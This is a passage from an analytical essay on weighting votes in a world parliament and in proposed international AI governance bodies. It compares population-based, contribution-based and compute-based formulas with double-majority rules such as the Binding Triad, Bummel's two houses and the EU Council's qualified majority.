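India and China would have about three times as much weight under the 0.9 rule as under the square-root rule, while Germany's share would hardly change. India and China would together have just under 29 percent of the total weight, so they could not jointly veto decisions that require a two-thirds majority. Fully proportional weights would give them that veto.

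Weights proportional to population would give India and China slightly too much influence, because they are so much larger than the other members. If the other 191 countries are treated as a mass of very small ones, India's Shapley-Shubik index at a simple majority is about 20 percent, while its share of the population is 17.8 percent. An Indian would have roughly a fifth more influence than someone in a small country. A small cut in India's and China's weights would correct this modest error.

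Most of these models leave out the fact that opinion is also shared across borders. Ten countries of 10 million people whose voters' opinions always shift together have the same combined expected margin as one country of 100 million. Proportional weights give the same total in both cases, but the square-root rule gives the ten countries together 3.2 times as much weight as the single country, so a region gains weight by being divided into more countries.

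A more serious problem is that most of the models assume each delegate follows the majority at home. Barberà and Jackson's formula also covers delegates who do not. If a dictator's vote is unrelated to what the people want, the citizens who agree with it are not expected to outnumber those who disagree, and the formula gives the country a weight of zero. No assembly that hopes for universal membership could adopt this, but it means that population weights for autocracies need some justification other than the welfare of their citizens.

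Equal influence is a poor reason to cut India's weight to its square-root share. If delegates vote individually, Penrose's own method leads to seats in proportion to population. If countries cast bloc votes, equal influence still requires weights nearly proportional to population, because compatriots tend to agree. Giving small states more than this needs another justification, such as securing their consent, giving them enough seats to include an opposition member, or protecting people who would otherwise always be outvoted.

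Surveys could resolve much of the remaining uncertainty. Researchers would need to ask representative samples in many countries of all sizes the same yes-or-no policy questions, then see how the average percentage margin varies with population. A sample of 1,000 people has a typical error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is precise enough. If Indians chose their answers by tossing coins, such a poll would put support outside the range from 45 to 55 percent on only about one question in 600.

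The same answers would show how closely opinion in different countries moves together, and comparing them with governments' votes at the UN would show how often delegates follow public opinion at home. The most useful number would be the exponent for margins outside the United States and Europe. If it were −0.2 instead of −0.1, India's fair share of a bloc vote would fall from 14.5 to about 11 percent, which is still more than twice its share under the square-root rule.

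## Votes weighted by wealth, contributions or AI capacity

Rules based only on population and statehood don't reflect who pays for a world parliament or who has to carry out its decisions. Several proposals for the UN therefore also count countries' wealth or financial contributions, and some recent plans for international AI bodies allocate votes by investment or technical capability.

### Schwartzberg's average of three shares

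In *Revitalizing the United Nations* (2004), the American geographer Joseph Schwartzberg gives each country a weight equal to the average of three percentages:

W = (P + C + M) / 3

P is the country's share of the total population of UN members, and C is its share of contributions to the UN's regular budget. M is its share of the UN's membership, which is now 1/193, or 0.518 percent, for every country. The three terms represent, in order, democracy, economic capacity and the legal equality of states.

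The UN revises its scale of contributions every three years. The UN General Assembly adopted the current scale, for 2025 to 2027, in December 2024. As the UN Committee on Contributions (2024) recommended, it is based on gross national income, a country's total income including earnings from abroad. Poorer countries get a reduction, and no country pays more than 22 percent. The scale gives the following weights with the 2025 populations.

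| | P (population) | C (budget) | M (membership) | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 17.9% | 1.1% | 0.52% | 6.5% |
| China | 17.3% | 20.0% | 0.52% | 12.6% |
| United States | 4.2% | 22.0% | 0.52% | 8.9% |
| Nigeria | 2.9% | 0.2% | 0.52% | 1.2% |
| Germany | 1.0% | 5.7% | 0.52% | 2.4% |
| Tuvalu | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.52% | 0.17% |

Schwartzberg meant these as weights for the single vote each government would cast. Converted to seats in a house of 800, they would give about 101 to China, 71 to the United States, 52 to India, 19 to Germany, ten to Nigeria and one to Tuvalu.

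The formula is not degressively proportional, because a larger country can get fewer votes than a smaller one. Germany has about a third of Nigeria's population but twice its votes. The membership term still protects small states well, because it divides a third of all votes equally among members. The 129 smallest members would therefore have at least a quarter of the total even if they paid nothing.

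The weights have changed a lot since Schwartzberg first calculated them. In 2003 the United States had the largest, at 9.1 percent, followed by China with 7.7 and Japan with 7.3. China now has the largest, and Japan's has dropped to 3.0 percent. China's share of the budget was 1.5 percent in 2003. The Japan Times (2024) reports that it rose by 4.75 points in the latest revision alone, to 20.004 percent, while Japan's fell to 6.930 percent.

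In their 2020 chapter *The General Assembly*, Augusto Lopez-Claros, Arthur Dahl and Maja Groff revised the formula by replacing budget contributions with each country's share of world economic output. They average output at market exchange rates with output adjusted for price differences. The adjustment raises the figures for poor countries, where a dollar buys more. In India in 2017, for example, the average income was $1,976 at market rates but bought as much as $7,194 would in the United States.

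On 2017 data, this version gives China 11.99 percent of the votes, the United States 8.28, India 7.94, Germany 1.87, Nigeria 1.25 and Liberia 0.195. India gets more votes than it would under the UN scale, which reduces the contributions of countries with low incomes. By the chapter's measure, India had 5.4 percent of world output, but the UN charged it only 0.8 percent of the budget for 2019 to 2021. Output is the fairer measure of capacity because, if votes depended on contributions, a poor country would lose votes when its contribution was reduced.

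### Payment as a claim to votes

The main argument for weighting votes by financial contributions is that a parliament's decisions will be ignored if it disregards the countries it depends on. In 2003, 127 countries that together paid less than 0.9 percent of the UN budget could in theory have passed any General Assembly decision requiring a two-thirds majority. Schwartzberg argues that this is why rich countries are glad the Assembly can only make recommendations. He doubts that any major state would let it make binding decisions until votes reflect the distribution of power outside the UN.

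Small states would have to give up votes for this. On the 2003 figures, 158 of the 191 members would have lost votes, though each would have lost less than two thirds of what it had. Their combined share would have fallen from 83 percent of the total to 38 percent. Schwartzberg thinks the smaller share of an assembly with real powers is worth more than the larger share of one without. That may be true for a country that expects to be on the winning side fairly often, but a country that expects to lose has reason to prefer the powerless assembly, which cannot impose anything on it.

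In a later note for the World Federalist Movement – Canada, Schwartzberg explains which countries each term should satisfy. Populous poor countries gain from P, rich and powerful ones from C, and small ones from M. This makes the formula a plausible compromise, but it also means that the only basis for weighting the three terms equally is the hope that everyone will accept it. Lopez-Claros and his co-authors doubt M in particular and defend it mainly as a way to win small states' support for the change.

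The formula favours people who live in rich countries, which invites the complaint that money buys votes. A German would have about six and a half times the weight of an Indian. One percent of the UN's regular budget counts for as much as one percent of the world's population, or 82 million people. That budget was about $3.7 billion in 2025, so one percent cost less than $40 million. Governments cannot simply buy more weight, however, because the UN sets each country's contribution according to its income. Prussia had a similar system until 1918, when it elected its parliament in three classes of voters sorted by the tax they paid.

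Large contributors already expect influence in return for their money, even where they have no extra votes. In 1985 the Swedish prime minister, Olof Palme, proposed that no country should pay more than 10 percent of the UN budget, so that the organisation would depend less on any one donor. The United States would have saved a great deal of money, but the former UN official Kul Gautam, quoted by IPS News, says it opposed the idea because it feared losing influence. Under Schwartzberg's formula, a 10 percent cap would also cut the American share of the votes from 8.9 to 4.9 percent.

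Schwartzberg counts only contributions that a country has actually paid, to give governments a reason to pay on time. In his later version, C covers the past five years. The rule would matter now, because the United States paid nothing towards the regular budget in calendar year 2025, according to the Better World Campaign, and its unpaid contributions grew to nearly $2.2 billion. If every other country paid in full, missing one year in five would reduce the American weight from 8.9 to about 7.7 percent, and missing all five would reduce it to 1.6 percent. But the penalty could backfire. A government that withholds money because it dislikes the UN would lose influence, and might then see even less reason to pay.

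Weighting votes by economic output also rewards growth regardless of its effects on the environment or income distribution, though this incentive is as weak as the one population weights create for population growth. *The General Assembly* nevertheless treats its formula as transitional until better measures of welfare exist.

Whether poor countries lose depends on the system used for comparison. India and Nigeria would have less than half the share they would get if seats were allocated by population, but more than the 0.5 percent each has in the General Assembly. Liberia would have less weight than under equal votes, but three times as much as its population alone would give it. Large, poor countries stand to lose the most from a money term because the membership term helps them little.

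### Votes in the International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty, bases most of each member's votes on its quota, the sum it contributes to the fund. The 191 members share about 5.5 percent of all votes equally, compared with a third in Schwartzberg's formula. Population has no direct effect on a member's votes.

The IMF's published voting shares are 16.5 percent for the United States, 6.1 each for Japan and China, 5.3 for Germany, 2.6 for India, 0.5 for Nigeria and 0.03 for Tuvalu. Germany has twice India's votes, although India has 17 times as many people.

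According to *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025), the Fund's highest body, the Board of Governors, needs 50, 70 or 85 percent of the votes to make a decision, depending on its importance. Only the United States can block a decision alone when 85 percent is required. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) finds that voting power in the Fund would best match the members' vote shares at a threshold of 58 or 59 percent. Vote shares are therefore a poor guide to influence over decisions that need 85 percent.

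The IMF's voting shares also change slowly. China pays 20 percent of the UN budget but has only 6 percent of the votes in the IMF, and changing the quotas takes an 85 percent majority, which requires American consent. Reforms that members agreed on in 2010 took effect only in January 2016. Contributions therefore do not guarantee that votes will follow economic weight. A world parliament would need to update its formula automatically, because countries about to lose votes could otherwise delay the change.

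Despite all this, the IMF works, and China has stayed in it. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) describes the Fund and similar bodies as places where the two largest economies can cooperate and negotiate their differences. This is good evidence that governments will accept votes weighted by money. But the IMF lends its members' money, so it is reasonable for members who provide more to have more say over the loans. A parliament that decided how AI systems should treat religion or political dissent would not be spending members' money, so the IMF precedent supports weighting votes by contributions much more strongly for budgets than for other questions.

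### Different weights for different subjects

Bummel would let the rules vary by subject. Equality of states and population would always count, but budget contributions might count only for decisions about money. For climate change, he suggests including carbon dioxide emissions, either in total or per person.

In the climate example, giving more weight to countries with high total emissions would favour China, the United States and India, which have to do most of the work of reducing them. Countries such as Tuvalu, which emit almost nothing but have the most at stake, would get the least weight. Weighting by damage would do the reverse. Emissions measure both a country's ability to solve the problem, which is a reason to give it more votes, and its responsibility for causing it, which is a reason to give it fewer.

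Weighting votes differently by subject would also create disputes about which subject a proposal belongs to. A limit on the electricity that AI data centres may use could count as climate policy, trade policy or AI policy, each with its own distribution of votes. Governments would argue for whichever subject gave them the most weight. An independent court could settle these disputes, but it would then have a lot of influence over the results.

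### Investment and capability in plans for AI bodies

The most detailed recent plan to give votes by investment is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought. Under the plan, a group of countries would jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people, and would ban other frontier training runs. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

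Votes would follow ownership shares. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Later investors could buy 23 percent, though companies would get no votes for their shares. The last 10 percent would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that do not attack members or train frontier models without permission. Half of that 10 percent would be divided equally and half by population.

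A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include when to release a model and what limits to put on its "model spec", the document that sets out its values and behaviour.

If all the shares carried votes, the United States and the other eight founders would have 67 percent, just enough for a major decision. But if companies bought the whole 23 percent and the reserved shares did not vote, the United States alone would have 78 percent of the remaining votes. The only check on it would then be that five other founders had to agree.

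If every UN member qualified, India's share of the reserve would be about 0.9 percent and Tuvalu's 0.03 percent. Even these shares might bring no influence, because the draft treaty lists a say in decisions as a benefit for members but not for outsiders in good standing. China could join as an investor but not as a founder. The note calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as possibly the only feasible alternative to control by a single country.

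The model for this plan is Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how it worked. Each country's share of the votes depended on its use of the system, which was at first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 percent, and the rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 percent. Important decisions required the United States' votes plus another 12.5 percent, so the United States needed some European support. For some of these decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

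The United States kept the negotiations over Intelsat, the international satellite organization, away from the UN partly because it expected developing countries to demand one vote each. New agreements in 1973 capped its share of the vote at 40 percent and added an assembly with equal votes. This suggests that a dominant producer may accept less control later in return for more at the start. But the United States cared most about early control because it wanted to choose the type of satellite. Early choices could matter even more for AI, since values trained into the first powerful systems might shape later ones. A promise to renegotiate would then be worth much less to the countries left out at the start.

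Intelsat gave countries votes according to how much they used its satellites, and the United States had the most because Americans made the most international calls. The proposed successor for AGI would instead give votes for investing. Counting how much each country's people use AI would follow Intelsat more closely, and would probably help India and other populous countries.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an extreme form of weighting by capability. Its draft treaty aims to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people, and at first only the United States and China would sit on its Executive Council. They would set policy and adopt the budget by consensus, and either could veto the decisions of a technical body below the council. They could invite other parties to their discussions, but countries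 with nearly 80 percent of the world's people would have no vote on the council. Such a small council makes more sense for a treaty meant mainly to stop two rivals from racing each other than for a body that chooses AI values.

### Illustration: computing capacity in Schwartzberg's formula

None of these plans uses Schwartzberg's formula, but replacing its budget term with each country's share of AI computing capacity shows how much a capability measure can shift votes. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. *Compute Forecast*, from the scenario website Europe 2031, assumes that Europe's share is roughly 5 percent, and Germany's must be lower than Europe's. The table counts India, Nigeria and Tuvalu as having no capacity, but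 each percentage point they actually have would add a third of a percentage point to their share of the votes.

| | Share of AI computing capacity | Votes with capacity term | Votes with budget term |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | counted as 0 | 6.1% | 6.5% |
| China | 10% | 9.3% | 12.6% |
| United States | 72% | 25.6% | 8.9% |
| Nigeria | counted as 0 | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Germany | 0 to 5% | 0.5 to 2.2% | 2.4% |
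| Tuvalu | counted as 0 | 0.17% | 0.17% |

The United States would almost triple its share, and an American would have about 18 times the voting weight of an Indian. The two AI-producing countries would together have 35 percent, enough to block any decision that needs a two-thirds majority. With the budget term, they would have 21.5 percent, which is too little to block such a decision.

China's share of the votes depends heavily on how AI capacity is counted. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same estimate, puts China at 18 percent by number of chips but about 10 percent by performance, because China relies on weaker chips. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of capacity at the end of 2025. China would get 11.9 percent of the votes using the 18 percent figure and 7.6 percent using Epoch AI's.

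Computing capacity has other faults as a basis for votes. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so one member could reduce another's votes through its trade policy. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips may make up about a third of China's total, and China would have to declare them to get votes for them. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held an estimated 71 percent of the world's capacity at the end of 2025. If votes depended on where data centres are located, these companies could shift votes between countries by deciding where to build. If votes depended on ownership, a country that hosted the companies' data centres would get no votes for them.

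### Making AI and living with it

A country that produces a technology has some claim to a say in how the world governs it. The people who train models know what is possible and what it would cost, and decisions about AI values have no effect unless the companies that build the systems carry them out. If the United States and China both rejected a parliament's rules, those rules would have very little effect.

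Producing AI gives countries technical expertise, but no special insight into which values to choose. Producers' power to refuse is a reason to bargain with them, but it doesn't give them a right to decide. Carmakers know far more about cars than the public does, yet countries without a car industry still set safety standards for the cars on their roads.

The claim is weaker still when a whole country makes it. Most Americans have no part in training AI models and no say over the values that go into them. Giving their government a quarter of the world's votes because of data centres that a few companies own would reward 347 million people for something hardly any of them did. The companies' investors do risk their money, but they get profits in return.

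How much a decision affects people is a better basis for giving them a say over AI's values, because they have to live with the result. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026) reports that people in nearly 150 countries use AI, while the United States and China control most of the infrastructure behind it. Use is only a rough measure of how much AI affects someone, because people who have never used a chatbot can lose their jobs to one, and heavy users may hardly notice a change in its values. Until better measures exist, population is the most reasonable approximation, since it at least counts everyone AI might affect.

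Producers would still need some assurance before they joined, but extra votes are a clumsy way to give it. A weight of 25.6 percent would apply to every question, including those on which American companies have no special knowledge, and would not let the United States block a two-thirds decision alone. A separate right to be consulted on costs and technical feasibility would address the producers' best arguments without giving them more votes on values. If they still would not join, they could be given an open veto on a short list of subjects, which would at least let everyone see what had been conceded to them.

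## Two chambers and combined majorities

Schwartzberg's formula combines population, UN budget contributions and statehood into one weight, so a country that is weak on one measure can make up for it on another. A plan can instead count the same vote several times under different rules and require a majority each time. This avoids having to decide how many people should count as much as one percent of the UN budget, which is the hardest part of the combined formula to justify. But a proposal that wins large majorities under two rules still fails if it falls short under a third.

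Suppose the General Assembly votes on a levy on international flights, and every member supports it except the United States, Japan and Germany. Under the rule, the levy passes only if its supporters make up two thirds of the states, have two thirds of the population and pay two thirds of the UN's regular budget.

| Test | In favour | Needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 98.4% (190 of 193) | 66.7% | Passes |
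| Population | 93.2% | 66.7% | Passes |
| Budget contributions | 65.4% | 66.7% | Fails |

The levy fails, although only three governments oppose it. Under Schwartzberg's weights it would have 85.7 percent of the votes and pass easily.

### The Binding Triad

The rule in this example is the **Binding Triad**, a plan by Richard Hudson, who reported on the UN for 20 years and then ran the Center for War/Peace Studies in New York. In *Binding Triad*, Hudson blamed the world's crises on an obsolete system of fully sovereign states. Under the rule, the General Assembly could make binding decisions and would become the top level of a global federation.

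*Binding Triad, Anyone?* (Silva, 1990) reviewed a video in which Hudson presented the plan. The Assembly could not decide any country's internal affairs and would have no military forces, and the World Court would settle doubtful cases. Diplomats from UN member states tried out the rule at three weekend mock sessions.

Later accounts of Hudson's plan give different thresholds. Silva describes two thirds on each of the three counts. The Foreign Service Journal (2006) describes three simple majorities, while Bummel describes two thirds of the states plus simple majorities of population and contributions. World Federalist Movement – Canada's *Binding UNGA Decisions Without Charter Amendment* (2017) contains a related plan that requires the support of two thirds of the members voting and of states with at least half the world's population. Silva's version is probably closest to the original,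 because it comes from Hudson's own presentation while he was still promoting the plan.

The flight levy would pass if it needed only simple majorities of population and contributions. If decisions need two thirds on every count, India and China can together block any of them, since they have 35.2 percent of the population of UN members. The United States and China can do the same because they pay 42 percent of the budget. The United States can also block a decision with Japan and Germany, as in the example, but China, Japan and Germany pay only 32.6 percent and would need a fourth country.

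Like Schwartzberg, The Foreign Service Journal argues that counting contributions would encourage prompt payment. If the test counted only money received, the United States would have had no weight under it in 2025, when it paid nothing. If every other country had paid in full, China and Japan would together have made 34.5 percent of contributions, enough to block a decision. Old Dominion University's *Fair and Efficient Funding* counts China among the late payers too, so the power to block decisions could shift depending on when countries paid. Averaging contributions over several years, as in Schwartzberg's later formula, would prevent most of these shifts.

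### Bummel's two houses

Bummel would divide the main tests between two assemblies. Governments would keep one vote each in the General Assembly, and his 800-seat parliamentary assembly would sit beside it as a citizens' house. The Czech president Václav Havel had suggested two similar "pillars" at the UN's Millennium Summit in 2000, in a speech that the Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly quotes in *How democratic is the General Assembly of the United Nations?*

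Bummel prefers adding a second house to giving governments weighted votes, because a second house avoids bloc votes. Delegates in this house would form political groups, each with at least 25 members from three or more world regions.

A binding law would usually need three quarters or four fifths of the votes in both houses. On budgetary or economic matters, the governments in favour would also have to account for two thirds of contributions. Even then, a quarter of the world's national parliaments could stop the law by objecting within nine months.

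If all 193 governments vote, 49 can block a law that needs a three-quarters majority, and 39 can block one that needs four fifths. The 39 smallest members have about 14 million people, or 0.2 percent of humanity, but like other coalitions of tiny states, they are unlikely to agree on much. A more plausible coalition of 39 would be the EU's 27 members and 12 other rich countries, such as the United States, Japan and South Korea.

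In the citizens' house, 201 delegates could block a law that needs a three-quarters majority, and 161 could block one that needs four fifths. India, China and the United States together have 172 delegates, who could block a law at four fifths if they all voted the same way. At three quarters, they would also need the delegates from Indonesia and Pakistan. Because delegates vote individually, a worldwide party with just over a quarter of the seats is more likely to block a law than any group of countries.

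Bummel is right that, on current figures, no single country could block a decision, but the United States and China together could block one on money matters because they pay well over a third of the budget. He would replace the UN's scale of contributions with a uniform charge of 0.75 percent of national income and cap each country's share at a fifth of the total. The two would probably still pay more than a third between them.

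The parliaments could also veto a law if 49 of them objected. That is the same as the number of governments needed to block a law under a three-quarters requirement, but the parliaments need not be from the same countries as those governments, because a government may vote for a law that an opposition majority in its parliament rejects.

Schwartzberg objects to dividing the UN into one house based on population and another in which countries have equal votes. He notes that UN members differ in population far more than the units represented in any national legislature, and he cannot imagine the United States, other major Western powers or Japan accepting a system based mainly on population. This objection is weaker against Bummel's plan than against a house with seats allotted strictly by population, because India and China would have 19 percent of the seats in Bummel's citizens' house, and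 that house could not pass a law without the governments' agreement.

### Three houses for a federation of the Earth

The Constitution for the Federation of Earth adds two houses to its 1,000-member House of Peoples. Martin describes a House of Nations in which each nation has one, two or three members, depending on its population. The third house, the House of Counselors, has 200 members, ten from each of 20 world regions. Students and faculty in higher education nominate them, and the other two houses elect them in joint session. The counselors are supposed to represent the good of humanity as a whole.

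The draft does not limit "nations" to today's states. Martin mentions the Kurds and Puerto Rico as possible additions, so the House of Nations could represent some peoples that one vote per state leaves out.

Whether the extra houses protect anyone depends on whether the three houses vote jointly or separately, and according to Martin they vote together on many occasions. With 193 nations, the House of Nations would have at most 579 members, so even with all 200 Counselors on its side it could not outvote the 1,000 members of the House of Peoples. If united, the House of Peoples could therefore win any joint vote decided by simple majority, even if both other houses opposed it. It could also decide which nominees became Counselors, so they would be a doubtful check on it even when the houses vote separately.

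Separate votes in the two chambers would protect small nations. Suppose the House of Nations had three members from each nation with at least 100 million people, two from each with at least 10 million, and one from each of the rest. It would have 302 members, and the 126 smallest countries, with 8 percent of the world's people, could block a simple majority. In the House of Peoples, blocking one would take all the members from the seven most populous countries.

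### The EU's double majority

Only one of these designs, the EU's, has been in regular use. National ministers vote on EU laws in the Council of the European Union, which works alongside the European Parliament. According to the Council's *Qualified majority*, a law needs the support of 55 percent of member states, or 15 of 27, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against. The required share of states rises to 72 percent, or 20 states, for proposals that do not come from the European Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief.

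On the UN's 2025 figures, the EU has about 449 million people. The 13 smallest states, from Malta up to Bulgaria, can together block a law with just under 10 percent of that population. States with more than 35 percent of the population can also block one, but only if there are at least four of them. Germany, France and Italy together have 47 percent, so they need a fourth state, which can be as small as Malta.

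The Greek Ministry of Justice's *The new voting system in the Council of Ministers* explains that the four-state rule is meant to keep a very small number of populous states from stopping a decision. Under the same rule, the United States, Japan and Germany would be one country short of a blocking minority, and the flight levy would pass instead of failing. A fourth opponent, however small, would restore the veto, so the rule makes blocking only slightly harder for countries that can find allies.

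States that fall short of a blocking minority can still delay a vote. CVCE, a research centre on European integration, describes the "Ioannina compromise", which since April 2017 has applied to groups with at least 55 percent of the population or of the number of states needed to block. That means eight states, or about 19 percent of the EU's population, so Germany and Lithuania together have enough people to qualify. If such a group objects, the Council postpones the vote and looks for a solution that meets its concerns within a reasonable time.

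Good figures for how often the population test changes a result are hard to find. The Council adopts about 80 percent of EU laws by qualified majority, but this only shows how often the rule applies. Counting failed votes would also miss much of the effect, because a proposal that clearly lacks support is likely to be amended or withdrawn before ministers vote on it.

If every government decided its vote by coin toss, 15 or more would support a proposal about 35 percent of the time, but only about 13 percent of proposals would also meet the population test. The population test would therefore stop nearly two thirds of the proposals that enough states supported. The real proportion is probably much lower, because governments negotiate rather than vote at random.

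### Who can block what

The table compares the smallest blocking groups, assuming every member votes and all delegates from a country vote the same way. The Federation of Earth row also assumes separate votes and the illustrative scale for the House of Nations.

| Rule | Smallest states able to block | Most populous countries able to block | Largest contributors able to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding Triad, two thirds on each count | 65 states, 78 million people | India and China | United States and China |
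| Binding Triad, simple majorities | 97 states, 283 million people | The seven largest, from India to Brazil | United States, China, Japan and a fourth country |
| Bummel, three quarters | 49 states, 31 million people | The five largest, from India to Pakistan | United States and China, on money matters |
| Bummel, four fifths | 39 states, 14 million people | India, China and the United States | United States and China, on money matters |
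| Federation of Earth | 126 states, 660 million people | The seven largest, from India to Brazil | No contributions test |
| EU Council | 13 states, 44 million people | Germany, France, Italy and any fourth state | No contributions test |

With simple majorities, the fourth contributor could be quite small. The United States, China and Japan pay 48.9 percent of the budget, so India's 1.1 percent would bring the total to exactly half. The mixed version of the Triad that Bummel describes combines the 65 states of the first row with the larger groups of the second.

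### Why added majorities protect the existing state of affairs

To pass a proposal, its supporters must meet every test. To block one, its opponents need to defeat only one:

able to pass = meets test 1 **and** test 2 **and** test 3

able to block = defeats test 1 **or** test 2 **or** test 3

If the existing thresholds stay the same, adding a test cannot help a proposal pass. Every group that could block a proposal before still can, and the new test may give another group a veto. For instance, a contributions test gives the United States, Japan and Germany a veto as a group, and the 65 smallest states keep theirs.

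A combined majority requirement therefore favors whatever rule applies when no decision is reached, even if every threshold is one half. Suppose the 100 smallest states, with about 4 percent of the world's people, oppose a worldwide ban on some product, while the other 93 states want one. If there is no ban, a proposal to introduce one fails because most states oppose it. If the ban already exists, a proposal to repeal it fails because states with most of the world's people want to keep it.

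A single simple majority has no such bias. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* explains this with May's theorem, a result in voting theory that only majority rule meets four conditions. Two of these are anonymity, which means that the procedure treats all voters identically, and neutrality, which means that reversing everyone's preferences reverses the decision. Ordinary supermajority rules are anonymous but not neutral. Combined majorities are not neutral either, and counting states or money also gives citizens of different countries unequal weight.

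The advantage goes to those who are content with the existing rules, or with having none. On climate change they are often large emitters, and on AI they would include companies that now choose their models' values themselves.

Designers can change what happens when the two houses disagree, for example by giving a law an expiry date so that it lapses unless both houses renew it. Bummel proposes something similar for security. He would replace the Security Council with a 30-seat body, with 20 seats filled by the General Assembly and ten by the citizens' house. This body could make binding decisions by a two-thirds majority, but either house could repeal its decisions by a simple majority. They would therefore be easier to undo than ordinary laws, which is sensible for a small committee that can authorise the use of force.

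### Broad consent and paralysis

Bummel defends the high thresholds by arguing that a simple majority in both houses would not give binding world law enough legitimacy for a long time. The Foreign Service Journal makes the same case for the Triad, whose decisions would have the support of most states, most people and most of those who pay. O'Neill and Peleg add the practical point that if an organisation's formal decisions depart too far from the real distribution of power, large states may take part less or work behind the scenes to undo them. A law that passes three different tests is less likely to meet such resistance.

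Qvortrup and Trueblood, in *The case for supermajority requirements in referendums*, defend high thresholds for binding referendums on constitutional questions. They argue that without such thresholds, these votes cannot provide the equality that majority rule is supposed to offer. World laws are only partly comparable, but many of them, like constitutional changes, would be hard to reverse, and people who disliked them could not escape by moving to another country.

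The main objection is that a small minority can block what almost everyone else wants. Melissa Schwartzberg's *Counting the Many*, a history and critique of supermajority rules, gives the example of the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equal rights for women into the US Constitution. Congress approved it in 1972 by far more than the necessary two thirds, and 30 states had ratified it by the end of 1973. It needed 38, three quarters of the states, and still fell short when the deadline passed in 1982. The New Republic's review of the book, *The Filibuster Does Not Protect Minority Interests*, concludes from it that supermajority rules are suspect wherever people believe in the equal political dignity of voters.

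How serious this objection is depends on the alternative. Bummel compares his plan with treaty negotiations, in which the least ambitious country can often hold everyone else to what it will accept, and other countries can stay out. Even a four-fifths rule is easier to meet than unanimity. But decisions would be much harder to make under his plan than in a General Assembly that could pass binding laws by two thirds of the states.

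Bummel also cites a simulation in which several generations shared a natural resource. They almost always exhausted it when each person decided separately how much to take, but preserved it every time when they decided by majority vote. This is a good argument for making decisions together, but not for requiring a four-fifths majority. A simple majority could stop a fifth of the voters from taking more than the resource could sustain, but under a four-fifths rule that fifth would be close to blocking any limit.

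One way around a deadlock is enhanced cooperation, an idea Bummel takes from the EU. A group of countries could adopt a regulation that applies only to them. This would work well for a shared research programme, but badly for a tax or safety standard that companies could avoid by moving outside the group.

Requiring the support of four fifths of the governments is probably too demanding for ordinary laws, since it lets a fifth of the states block what nearly everyone else wants. Requiring two thirds of the states and a majority in a citizens' house would still ensure broad support. If vetoes based on financial contributions also required a minimum number of countries, as the EU requires for vetoes based on population, two large contributors could not block a budget alone.

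The choice need not be final at the start. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, in *A World Parliamentary Assembly*, propose a citizens' assembly that would at first only advise the General Assembly. They think the General Assembly could set up this assembly without amending the UN Charter, but would probably need a two-thirds vote. Bummel thinks a simple majority would be enough. In either case, the Security Council's permanent members could not veto it. Clark and Sohn considered a second chamber in the 1950s but did not recommend one.

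Their model is the European Parliament, whose predecessor first met in 1958 with 142 members drawn from national parliaments. Successive treaties expanded its powers, and it now decides many laws jointly with the Council. An advisory house would have no veto, but its votes could show how often its majorities differ from those of governments before anyone has to decide whether laws should need its consent.

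## Who is counted, who fills the seats and how they vote

The same seat formula can produce very different parliaments, depending on which people count towards a country's population, who fills the seats of countries without free elections, and whether delegates vote with their compatriots or with a political group.

### Residents, citizens or adults

The UN's population figures include everyone who lives in a country, whatever their nationality or age. About one in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates is a citizen. If 800 seats were divided by population, the country would get one seat for its 11 million residents, but none if only citizens were counted.

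A count of citizens would also let governments change their totals by changing their nationality laws. *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), an annual rating of political rights and civil liberties by the American organisation Freedom House, reports that the citizenship of 1.9 million residents of the Indian state of Assam is still in doubt after officials completed a register of citizens in 2019. India would not lose a seat if the count left them out, but nobody would represent them.

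Counting only adults favours countries with older populations. Roughly half of Nigerians are under 18, compared with three in ten people worldwide and one in five in China. If seats were allocated by adult population, Nigeria would have about 17 instead of 23, and China about 156 instead of 138.

The main argument against counting all residents is that a government gains seats for people it does not allow to vote. The US Constitution originally counted three fifths of enslaved people, which gave slave-owning states extra seats in Congress but did not give enslaved people a vote. Counting residents is still probably the best way to divide seats in a world parliament, because its decisions would also affect children and foreigners, and because governments have less control over who lives in a country than over who is a citizen or a registered voter.

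### Disputed territories and doubtful censuses

China would have 141 seats instead of 138 if the 31 million people of Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao were counted in its population. It is harder to settle whether Taiwan's voters or the government in Beijing would choose Taiwan's two delegates.

Freedom House's *FAQ* lists the organisation's criteria for rating a territory separately, including a separate government, reasonably stable boundaries and distinctly different conditions for political rights. A world parliament could use similar criteria to decide which territories elect their own delegates. But Freedom House can say its ratings take no position on sovereignty, whereas many governments would see a seat in parliament as recognition.

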